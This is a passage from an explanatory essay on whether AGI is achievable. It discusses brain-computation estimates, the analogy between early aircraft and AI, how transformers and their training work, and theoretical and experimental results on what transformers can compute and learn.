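| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of charged particles | about $10^6$ | $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ |
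| Deep networks trained to imitate real or simulated cells | $10^7$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{18}$ to $10^{21}$ | $10^{27}$ to $10^{30}$ |

At the upper end of the range in the last row, a 30-year life would take about 2,000 times as much computation as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. There are good reasons to think this is too high. Beniaguev wanted an accurate imitation, not the one that needed the least computation, and much of what a cell does may not affect how well a person thinks. But nobody yet knows which parts can safely be left out, so the range remains very wide.

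### Brette's objection to the computer comparison

All these estimates compare the brain to a computer, which some neuroscientists think is a mistake. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, Brette argues that the brain can't literally be a computer because nobody can program it. Programming something means freely changing parts of it to achieve a goal. Evolution doesn't do this to brains, since it has no goals and the genome doesn't specify the strength of each synapse. Brains don't program themselves either, because synapses change according to their own biological rules. A cat, for example, can't rewire itself to play chess.

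Brette also addresses the point that a network of simple artificial neurons can carry out any logical function. The network can do this only if somebody sets its connections to the right values. A heap of transistors could also compute anything if somebody wired it correctly, but we don't call the heap a computer. The engineer of a model decides which numbers stay fixed while it runs and which change, whereas a brain has no such division because its synapses change as it works.

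This is a good objection to the idea that the mind is software that could run unchanged on something other than the brain, but a much weaker objection to AGI. The existence proof requires only that some program could reproduce what the brain does, whether or not the brain itself is programmable. A laptop can simulate a basic pocket calculator, for example, even though the calculator can't be programmed. A simulation can also treat the strengths of synapses as quantities that change while it runs, as long as somebody knows the rule for changing them. The objection doesn't undermine Carlsmith's estimates either, because he estimates how many FLOP a computer would need to do the same tasks as the brain, without assuming that the brain performs anything like FLOP.

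### Whether ignorance counts against other designs

For now, ignorance of the brain rules out copying one, so anyone who expects AGI soon needs to expect it from a different design.

The same ignorance is a weaker argument against those other designs. Engineers built chess programs that beat every human player without finding out how a grandmaster's neurons choose a move, much as aircraft builders didn't need a full account of how birds fly. Engineers can also build a neural network without fully understanding how it works, because training finds the parameters. Carlsmith quotes Lillicrap and Kording, who note that researchers can have a complete description of a trained network and still not understand how it works.

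The uncertainty about how much computing power is needed also affects emulation more than other designs. Carlsmith compares his question to studying a steel bridge to estimate how many bricks would be enough to build one. It might turn out that 100,000 bricks are enough, but another design might need far fewer. Similarly, even if reproducing every neuron's behaviour took $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, a machine that did the same tasks differently might need only a small fraction of that. It might also need more, if the brain's methods are unusually efficient.

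Critics can still argue more narrowly that intelligence may depend on something brains do that engineers haven't noticed, such as a way of learning from very few examples. Any design that lacked it would fall short, and nobody could tell by comparing the design with the brain. This is a fair reason to doubt confident predictions about a particular machine, but it isn't evidence that such an ingredient exists or that engineers couldn't find a substitute. Because nobody has a list of what a brain needs to be intelligent, the best way to judge a different design is to build it and test what it can do.

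## The comparison with birds and early aircraft

In 1903 nobody could fully explain how birds fly, but that year two bicycle makers flew a machine with propellers and wings that didn't flap. People who think AGI is achievable often cite this as a case of engineers building something before anyone understood the natural version. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Birds fly by complicated means, which the first aircraft builders didn't fully understand.
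2. Those builders still made a machine that flew, with a much simpler design than a bird's.
3. General intelligence is like flight in this respect.
4. So engineers can probably produce general intelligence with a simpler design than the brain's, before they understand the brain.

The first two premises are matters of history, and almost all the disagreement is about the third. If the argument works, it supports the claim that a design for AGI can be found, but it doesn't show how much computation the simpler design would need.

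### Why a brain would look complicated anyway

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) defends the comparison in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, was arguing about when transformative AI will arrive, not about whether AGI is possible. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world enormously, and for Kokotajlo it could include very good research tools as well as AGI. His opponents thought that it must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He thinks these features are almost no evidence that such AI is hard to build.

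He imagines two people, Shorty and Longs, arguing about AI and then, in nearly the same words, about flying machines in the late 1800s. Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years of people being able to train a brain-sized network for the length of a human lifetime. By Carlsmith's central estimate, some training runs have already used that much computation. Longs replies that brains learn differently from artificial networks, that they recover from damage, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them. In the conversation about flight, Shorty expects a flying machine soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs objects that birds flap, regrow feathers and soar in ways nobody can explain. People built flying machines even though Longs was right about birds.

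Suppose that a very simple network would be enough for transformative AI if it were ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. Kokotajlo argues that our brains would look just as they do now, for five reasons:

- Evolved things usually puzzle us, even when a simple design would do the same job. People used to watch buzzards glide without flapping and had no idea that the birds were riding rising air.
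- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even harder. Natural selection therefore favours intricate tricks that save neurons.
- An animal with a ten times longer childhood would have far more chances to be eaten, so instincts are often safer than learning.
- Evolution tests millions of animals in every generation anyway, so trying out elaborate brain designs costs nothing extra.
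- An animal with a blank brain might be very capable and have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's built-in structure may be there to give animals the right motives, and may add little to their abilities.

In terms of probability, let $C$ be the fact that the brain is complicated and hard to understand. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a simple design would be enough for AGI, and $N$ the hypothesis that it wouldn't. Then

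$$\frac{P(S\mid C)}{P(N\mid C)} = \frac{P(C\mid S)}{P(C\mid N)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(N)}.$$

If the brain would almost certainly be complicated under both hypotheses, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and learning $C$ changes very little. For example, if $P(C\mid N)$ is 1 and $P(C\mid S)$ is 0.95, someone who started at 50 per cent for $S$ should drop to about 49, and someone who started at 5 per cent should stay at about 5. The five reasons therefore remove one argument that AGI is hard, but they don't give us a reason to think it is easy.

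Kokotajlo asks anyone who bases an objection on a property of the brain to show both that transformative AI needs this property and that engineers won't work out how to get it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. He thinks someone could make a good case of this kind from how little data people need to learn, though he didn't accept it himself.

Flight shows how hard this test is to apply in advance. A sceptic in 1895 could have pointed to flapping, which turned out to be unnecessary, or to steering and balance, which were necessary. A sceptic who chose steering and balance would have identified the main obstacle but still been wrong about the date, because it took only about ten more years to overcome.

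### Langley's better engine

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was crucial to flight before he had any data. He then looked up the Wright brothers' engine, found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle, and hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The graph of these figures shows that engines improved over time and that powered flight arrived at about the point where they matched birds. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but that progress in engines determined the decade in which it was invented.

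Nanjajjar acknowledges that he couldn't find figures for many early engines, that the bird muscle data come from a single species, and that many of the steam engine weights are for whole locomotives. A bigger problem is that the engine with by far the best power-to-weight ratio in 1903 belonged to someone who failed to fly.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model in 1896. He then spent years working on a version that could carry a person. According to Google Arts & Culture, no engine had a better power-to-weight ratio than the one he used in it until 1906. The table compares Langley's engine with the Wrights' and with an earlier version of his own. His assistant, Charles Manly, had that earlier version running by September 1900, according to AviationPros' *Past Contact! Mechanics in Aviation History*.

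| Engine | Horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Manly's experimental engine, 1900 | 18.5 | about 280 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 52.4 | about 680 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 12 | about 100 |

The last figure assumes that the Wrights' engine weighed 200 pounds, the most they had planned for.

According to Monash University, Langley's machine snagged on its launching mechanism and fell into the Potomac on October 7, 1903, then collapsed in the air on December 8. The Wrights flew nine days later. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces an account by the National Air and Space Museum, attributes the failures to Langley's decision simply to scale up his models, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls didn't suit a full-sized machine. If you double every length in a design, the wings have four times the area but the machine weighs about eight times as much, so each square foot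 of wing has to carry twice the load.

Neither attempt lasted long enough to show whether Manly, the pilot, could have steered. In 1914 another aircraft builder, Glenn Curtiss, tried Langley's machine again. By then the engine produced only about 35 horsepower, and floats had made the machine heavier, but it still had nearly twice the power per pound of the Wrights' first aircraft. It never stayed up for more than five seconds. His trials weren't a clean test of the 1903 design either, because Curtiss had replaced the flimsy ribs with stiffer ones and reshaped the propellers, as *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* explains.

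### What the Wrights had to find out

In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright argued that engines were already good enough. He pointed out that an 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground years earlier and failed only because nobody could balance and steer it. He considered every other difficulty minor.

Orville and Wilbur Wright describe how they kept their aircraft balanced in *The Early History of the Airplane*. Most earlier designers had set the wings in a shallow V so that the machine would right itself when it tipped. This worked in still air, but in wind it made the machine rock. Others had steered gliders by shifting their bodies, but a pilot can move only so far, and gusts push harder on larger wings. The Wrights built a machine with no tendency to right itself and gave the pilot a way to twist the wings. Twisting them made one side meet the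 air at a steeper angle than the other, so the wind supplied the force to restore balance. This force grew with the size of the wings.

Twisting the wings also created more resistance on the steeper wing, which slowed it and could make it sink when the pilot wanted it to rise. The Wrights eventually solved this with a rudder that moved together with the wings. Even after the first powered flights, their machine sometimes tipped over sideways in a turn, and they didn't fully fix this until September 1905, almost five years after their first glider.

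They also found that Wilbur had been too optimistic about wings. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. The calculation can be written as

$$L = k\,V^2\,S\,C.$$

$L$ is the lift, $V$ is the speed of the air and $S$ is the area of the wings. The constant $k$ is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind blowing squarely against one square foot, and $C$ depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. Recognised authorities gave values of $k$ that differed by 50 per cent. If the true value were a third lower than the published one, a glider would need about 22 per cent more wind than expected to leave the ground. The published values of $C$ for curved wings were no more reliable.

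The Wrights discarded the tables and made their own. In October 1901 they tested model wings on a horizontal bicycle wheel, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. They then built two testing machines and measured nearly 50 surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. They found that a flat square got more pressure from the wind at 30 degrees than at 45, which seemed so odd that they doubted it. To check it, they made a weathervane from two flat plates set 80 degrees apart. If the result was right, the vane wouldn't settle pointing into the wind, because any small turn would increase the pressure on the plate that was pushing it further round. The vane swung aside, as they had predicted from their figures. In 1902 they made nearly 1,000 flights in a glider based on the new tables.

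The Wrights also needed a theory of propellers, and hoped to borrow one from marine engineers. But after a century of ship propellers, the engineers had only rules of thumb. The Wrights worked out their own theory over several months, and their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or Maxim had managed. At the earlier efficiency, they would have needed 16 horsepower instead of 12.

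### Power or knowledge

The engine was easy by comparison. The Wrights had built only one petrol engine before, to run the machines in their workshop. They had the new one running six weeks after they started designing it, though they later realised that it gave less than half the power it should have. Manly's engine of 1900 was already more powerful and much lighter. It ran for only three or four minutes, but that was longer than any flight of 1903, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds.

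So for at least three years before the first flight, only knowledge was missing. That is compatible with Kokotajlo's claim about the decade. The Wrights' design would have been useless with the engines of 1850, and human muscle is, for its weight, only about a tenth as strong as a bird's. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris in a much cruder machine with a 50-horsepower engine, although Europeans had by then heard something about the Wrights' gliders. Flight would probably have arrived within a few years without the Wrights, and better engines would have made it easier.

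Kokotajlo also argues more generally that brute force can replace insight, because more power makes it easier to find a working design. Langley's failure doesn't refute this, since Kokotajlo doesn't claim that a bigger engine makes a bad design work. His example was a simple craft with a very powerful engine, rotors at both tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity wouldn't steady it. The error doesn't refute his general point, but he had made the same kind of mistake as the early designers, by assuming that with enough power the only remaining problem would be balance, and that it would be easy to solve.

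The history of flight suggests that sufficient computing power may be necessary for AI but not enough on its own. Aircraft flew soon after engines became powerful enough, but we can't infer from this how long the equivalent gap would be for intelligence. Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent weak evidence.

### Is intelligence enough like flight?

People can easily see whether a machine is flying, but they disagree about whether a machine is generally intelligent. Dresden Codak's satirical essay *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) makes fun of this difference by having birds dismiss "artificial flight" as a fantasy. In a passage that Boing Boing (2010) quotes, the birds define true flight as "powered, feathered locomotion through the air through the use of flapping wings". Aircraft don't meet that definition, but they still fly.

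Flight also had to be defined. When the Wrights claimed to be first, they specified that their machine had carried a man, taken off under its own power, kept up its speed on a level course and landed without being wrecked. Without the first condition, Langley would have beaten them by seven years. But once the conditions were set, a stopwatch and a tape measure were enough to check them. Nobody has an equally simple check for the ability to learn almost any cognitive task. This makes progress towards AGI harder to measure, and engineers who optimise for the wrong measure may build the wrong machine, but it doesn't show that AGI is unachievable.

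Another difference is that aircraft designers had a science of aerodynamics, though it was much less reliable than it now seems. The Wrights had to discard most of the published figures. They also built their engine with an aluminium alloy whose strength nobody could then explain. *The Wright 1903 Engine Part 1* (Simanaitis, 2018) quotes a study of this alloy, which was strengthened by fine particles of copper. The theory of this hardening process wasn't published until 1919.

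The Wrights could measure a small wing on a bench and calculate how a full-sized one would perform, but AI researchers can't test one component of a mind and calculate how intelligent the whole will be. On the other hand, a failed training run doesn't kill anyone. Gradient descent also adjusts billions of parameters without any theory of what they should be, whereas the Wrights had to choose each new wing shape themselves.

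An aircraft flies without being a model of a bird, and a chess program plays chess without being a model of a grandmaster. The point in The Conversation that a flight simulator doesn't transport anyone therefore doesn't weaken the analogy.

### What aircraft still can't do

Alexey Guzey's later satire, *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022), written with some help from the language model GPT-3, mocks people who list things AI can't do and overlook what it can. Its narrator is unimpressed by aircraft because they are so specialised. No plane can catch a goat and throw it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or hover in a storm like a hummingbird. The narrator concludes that birds' jobs are safe because birds are the only "general flight" machines.

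The narrator's facts about birds are mostly fair, though. Researchers at the University of Bristol study how eagles cope with gusts, in the hope of improving aeroplanes. The research group AI Impacts (2020) compared the efficiency of two animals with that of ten machines, and which is most efficient depends on the measure. The table shows some of the results, using the midpoint where AI Impacts gives a range.

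| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar aircraft | 112 | 1,490 |

By the first measure, the Wrights' aircraft was about 50 times worse than an albatross, and the Zephyr is about 50 times better. By the second, the butterfly is still at least 200 times better than any machine. The first aircraft could fly despite their poor efficiency because people could burn more fuel. Similarly, an inefficient AGI would still be an AGI, provided someone could pay for it.

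Guzey's joke works less well for generality. People wanted aircraft to carry them quickly through the air, and it didn't matter that an aircraft couldn't hunt, build a nest or lay eggs. But AGI, as defined here, has to do almost everything in its domain, including learning new tasks, and nobody has built a machine that does almost everything a bird does. A critic could accept the analogy and conclude that engineers will build extremely useful thinking machines that aren't general. A proponent could reply that general learning may itself be a single function, like flight, with many uses. The rewired ferrets are some evidence for that view, but aircraft aren't evidence either way.

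### Byrnes on building and understanding

Aircraft builders did not have to wait for biologists to explain animal flight. In 1996, the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* reported that researchers still struggled to explain exactly what an animal does when it flies. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes explains why people might also build AGI before they understand the brain.

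He thinks the brain probably does some useful things in ways that nobody will ever work out. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit with only 37 logic gates, which performed a task that seems impossible with so few. The circuit relied on strange physical effects, including some that differed between supposedly identical chips. Neurons have far more of these side effects for evolution to exploit. Biologists have spent decades studying a group of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach, and they still can't fully explain how it works.

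But those neurons only produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Byrnes argues that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and write a program that does the same. He even expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a tiny worm. It is very hard to tell whether any detail of the worm is an accident or helps it survive a rare danger. With human intelligence, engineers at least know which abilities they are looking for.

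A rhythm is a convenient example because a short description is enough to program it. A programmer couldn't work from short descriptions such as "hold a conversation" or "invent new technology." Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the useful part of human intelligence coming from something compact, such as a learning method. He believes the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning method, but he is much less confident about the older parts that control instincts. He describes his view that AGI may be a few decades away as a gut feeling without much justification, and acknowledges that many neuroscientists disagree.

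### Brooks and the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses aircraft to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares early AI to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects deep learning to transform the world as aircraft did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No improvement to a winged aircraft will get it there, because wings need air, so people will have to invent something like a rocket.

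He adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is. For a planet of radius $R$ and density $\rho$, the gravity at the surface is

$$g = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi G\rho R,$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. If Earth had the same density and twice the diameter, its gravity would be twice as strong, and rockets would need twice the speed to reach orbit. The difficulty would grow much faster than that. A rocket's starting mass divided by its final mass is $e^{v/u}$, where $v$ is the speed it has to gain and $u$ is the speed of its exhaust. Doubling $v$ squares the ratio, so a rocket that had to start at 20 times its final mass would now have to start at 400 times. Two centuries ago nobody could have said whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough to reach the Moon.

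Brooks acknowledges that he had his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. We know why an aeroplane can't reach the Moon, but he doesn't name anything that human-level intelligence requires and deep learning can't provide, so the analogy illustrates his forecast without supporting it. It also concerns a narrower question than the Wrights' example does, because Brooks doubts that present methods can reach AGI. He expects AGI to take a very long time, but his analogy leaves open that another method could succeed, as rockets did in reaching the Moon.

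### Choosing the examples

People can make AGI look easy by choosing aircraft as the comparison, or hard by choosing something else. Solar panels convert a larger share of sunlight into usable energy than leaves do, but they can't copy themselves, while the fastest-growing water plants can double in about half a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, argues that human technology far surpasses biology in many ways, but admits that people can't build a self-copying machine the size of a butterfly. No machine does everything a liver does, and no power station yet runs on nuclear fusion, which has powered stars for billions of years.

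Flight may also have been an unusually easy case. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. Humans may have prevented other species from evolving it, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat flight as typical.

Kokotajlo wanted someone to check more cases, and said that if flight turned out to be typical, this would be strong evidence for early AGI. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a plan to do this for 32 functions, including jumping, producing light, detecting sound and storing energy. For each one, researchers would record how long engineers took to match nature, how efficient their first success was and how closely it resembled the natural design. The project's page gives no results. The group's comparison of flying machines wouldn't count as a fair sample because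 its researchers chose the entries informally, and they describe the results as weak evidence.

A fair sample would need a list of functions chosen before anyone looked at how engineers had done. It would also need a measure fixed in advance for each function, since a monarch butterfly does better than the Zephyr on one measure and worse on the other. And it would have to include projects that people abandoned or are still working on, with their start dates, because otherwise it would contain mostly successes.

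The list of 32 is biased toward the functions engineers are most likely to match, because nearly everything on it has an obvious number to improve, such as height, brightness or strength. The liver is an exception, with hundreds of jobs that depend on one another. Before using the results to predict AGI, researchers would have to decide whether general intelligence is more like the liver's many connected jobs or like a function with one obvious measure.

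## How transformers work, what they can compute and how they improve with size

If thinking machines already have an equivalent of the aircraft's fixed wing, it is probably the transformer. A transformer is a neural network in which each position in a sequence draws information from other positions through a calculation called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed it to translate English into German and French (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). Training their larger version took three and a half days on eight chips and about $2.3\times10^{19}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 20 million times as much computation, but the basic design has changed surprisingly little.

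### From words to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The English-German system used about 37,000 different tokens. For each token in its vocabulary, the network stores a vector, a list of numbers, with 512 numbers in the smaller 2017 model. These numbers are parameters, so training sets them. Word order affects meaning, as in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", but attention by itself takes no account of it, so the network adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

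Next, the network multiplies the vector at each position by three tables of learned numbers to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. How well the query at one position matches the key at another determines how much of the second position's value flows to the first:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all the positions, stacked in rows, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. $QK^{T}$ contains a score for every pair of positions, found by multiplying the matching entries of a query and a key and adding the products. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, long vectors would give very large scores. Nearly all the weight would then go to one position,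 and the slopes that gradient descent relies on would be close to zero.

Take the three tokens "Anna lost her", with vectors of only two numbers, and suppose that the query at "her" is (2, 0).

| Token | Key | Value | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 |
| lost | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| her | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 |

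The score for "Anna" is $2\times2 + 0\times0 = 4$. The powers of $e$ are 16.9, 1 and 4.1, which add up to 22.0, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The output at "her" is the weighted sum of the values:

$$0.768\,(4,0) + 0.045\,(0,4) + 0.187\,(1,1) \approx (3.26,\ 0.37).$$

This is mostly Anna's value, so the position of "her" now holds information about the person the word refers to. In a real network these numbers come from training, and nobody programs in a rule about pronouns.

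A language model lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. At "lost", for example, it replaces the score for "her" with minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. Otherwise a network learning to predict the next word could copy it from the input. The 2017 model also ran eight attention calculations in parallel, each with its own tables, so that each could pick up different relationships between words.

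After attention comes a feedforward layer, a small network of ordinary artificial neurons that processes each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

The network adds the results of both steps to the existing vector. It performs the whole procedure six times in the 2017 model and 96 times in GPT-3, with different parameters each time. It then turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

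### Two kinds of training

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. The loss for one prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data. Earlier recurrent networks had to process a passage one token at a time. A transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, so a passage of a thousand tokens gives about a thousand predictions in a single pass.

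Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model make 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. In each attempt it produced a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that becomes part of the input for the final answer. A program checked the answers and gave each attempt a reward, $r_i$. The training signal for an attempt depends on how it compares with the others:

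$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \text{average reward of the 16 attempts}.$$

If four attempts earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens in each correct attempt, with a strength of 0.75, and lowers the probability of those in each incorrect attempt, with a strength of 0.25. The model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or always fails, because every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero.

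Turing worried that learning from rewards alone would be too slow. This matters less for a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, because it succeeds often enough for the rewards to be useful.

### One design for many tasks

The attention formula works on any sequence of vectors, whether or not they represent language. Engineers can cut a photograph into square patches and treat each patch as a token, treat a protein as a string of amino acids, or combine a robot's camera images, joint angles and motor commands into one sequence. In 2022 DeepMind trained a transformer called Gato on many kinds of sequence. With one set of parameters, it could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though often less well than specialised systems. *Machine Learning* (2025) credits transformers with contributing to breakthroughs in many areas of science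 and industry.

The training objective isn't always the same. For proteins, researchers often hide some of the amino acids and train the network to predict them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a folded protein, combines attention with many components designed for that purpose.

Transformers show that one kind of artificial network can learn several jobs, as experiments on rewired ferrets suggested brain tissue can. This is evidence about whether people can find a way to build AGI, because they may not have to discover a separate method for each job. But someone still has to supply the data for each one. Gato, for example, learned to stack blocks from recordings of block-stacking rather than from text about it.

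A trained transformer can also pick up a task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. OpenAI demonstrated this on a large scale with GPT-3 in 2020. Given the input "tar → rat, pets → step, loop →", a capable model will continue with "pool", although its parameters haven't changed. Researchers at Anthropic traced a simple form of this ability to attention calculations that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. In-context learning matters here because AGI must be able to learn new tasks, but its effects last only while the examples remain in the input.

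### Existence theorems

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved universal approximation theorems. These show that a network with one layer of neurons between its input and output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as you like, if it has enough neurons.

For inputs made of 0s and 1s, a network can compute any rule if it has one neuron for each possible input, which responds only to that input and is connected to the right output. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, uses eight such neurons to prove that one transformer layer can compute any rule that depends on three bits. With 300 bits, the same method would take $2^{300}$ neurons, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a network is a lookup table, like the one for conversation described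 earlier. Universal approximation guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small enough to build or that gradient descent will find it.

These theorems cover inputs of a fixed size, whereas a Turing machine accepts inputs of any length and can run indefinitely. In 2021 Jorge Pérez and colleagues published a proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers have unlimited precision and it can take unlimited steps. The first assumption is very strong, since a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole library. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), later proofs need precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length, so squaring the length doubles the number of digits. These proofs still assume that the transformer can take unlimited steps.

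No real transformer meets these conditions, but a laptop isn't strictly a Turing machine either, because its memory is finite. Turing completeness answers the objection that transformers are the wrong kind of machine for general computation. But it is weak evidence that they could become intelligent, because Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is also Turing-complete, and nobody expects it to become intelligent.

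### Keeping track of swaps

Suppose there are five cups in a row with a differently coloured ball under each, and someone announces a long series of swaps, such as "first and third, third and fifth". To report the final order, you would probably keep track of the order after every swap. A transformer that answers immediately can't do this, because it has a fixed number of layers however many swaps there are.

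The relevant class of problems is called TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes it as the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose size grows at most polynomially. Each component does something simple, such as checking whether more than half of its inputs are on. These circuits can perform many operations in parallel but very few in sequence.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on proofs that a transformer that writes no intermediate text can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Tracking a series of swaps among five objects almost certainly lies outside TC⁰, because David Barrington showed in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that most computer scientists believe is larger. The problem is easier with four objects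 or fewer.

The limit applies to series of unlimited length, so it can be mild in practice. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, handling about a thousand swaps in ten rounds and about a million in twenty. But for some other problems that a computer can solve step by step, nobody knows a similar parallel shortcut, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

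With a chain of thought, the transformer can write down the order of the balls after each swap, as a person would. Starting from ABCDE, it can write CBADE after swapping the first and third balls, then CBEDA after swapping the third and fifth. Each line requires only the previous line and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal show how the range of problems a transformer can solve for an input of length $n$ grows with the length of the chain.

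| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more, with no known useful example |
| About $n$ | Tasks with a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 orders of five balls |
| About $n^2$ | Whether you can get from one place to another along one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

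The last row includes most of what people use computers for. In the proof, the transformer simulates one step of a Turing machine with each token it generates. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified transformer design, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that a chain of thought also lets transformers solve inherently sequential problems when the precision is fixed.

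So if some program with a reasonable running time would be generally intelligent, some transformer with a long enough chain of thought could run it, though it might take impractically long. If a problem of length 1,000 needs $n^3$ steps, the chain has a billion tokens, which would take almost four months to generate at 100 tokens a second. Like universal approximation, the theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that learning could find them, which was the subject of van Rooij and colleagues' disputed theorem.

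### A rule withheld from training

Many critics think that training can't find such parameters for anything really new. They argue that transformers only interpolate, handling new cases by their similarity to cases in the training data. This is hard to test on a large language model, because nobody can be sure that its training data didn't contain something similar. Gray therefore tested it on a problem small enough to control completely.

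Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict four steps ahead in a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise becomes 0. This rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray withheld one entry by not scoring the transformer's predictions wherever that pattern occurred. The only remaining evidence for that entry was indirect. A wrong guess for a withheld cell would cause errors in the transformer's predictions for neighbouring cells one step later, which Gray did score.

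Suppose the missing entry is 110, which should give 0 because it has two 1s. The most similar patterns are 010, 100 and 111, which all give 1. Changing any single cell always reverses the answer, so the closest examples are always misleading. Now let each of the other seven patterns vote, with weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3 \ge 0$ for patterns that differ in one, two or three cells. The total vote for the right answer is

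$$-3w_1 + 3w_2 - w_3 \le 0.$$

Gray proves that several standard ways of predicting by similarity also fail on this rule.

After 50 passes through the training data, the transformer had recovered the missing entry in 8 of 80 runs, all with two of the eight patterns. Gray then ran the other six patterns for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. A run counted as a success if the transformer correctly predicted at least 70 per cent of the withheld cells, and the best runs reached 100 per cent.

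Guessing could account for some of the 47, because a network that settled on an answer at random would be right about half the time when only one yes-or-no entry is missing. But the successes don't look like guesses. With these six patterns, no run had succeeded after 50 passes, but after 220 passes all ten runs succeeded on four of them. Accuracy on the withheld cells stayed near zero until the transformer got about 85 per cent of the other cells right, then rose sharply.

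Gray also tried a more complicated rule with 32 entries and withheld eight of them. All ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7 per cent. When the transformer had to predict only one step ahead, which removed the indirect evidence, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. When Gray withheld half of the entries, every run failed.

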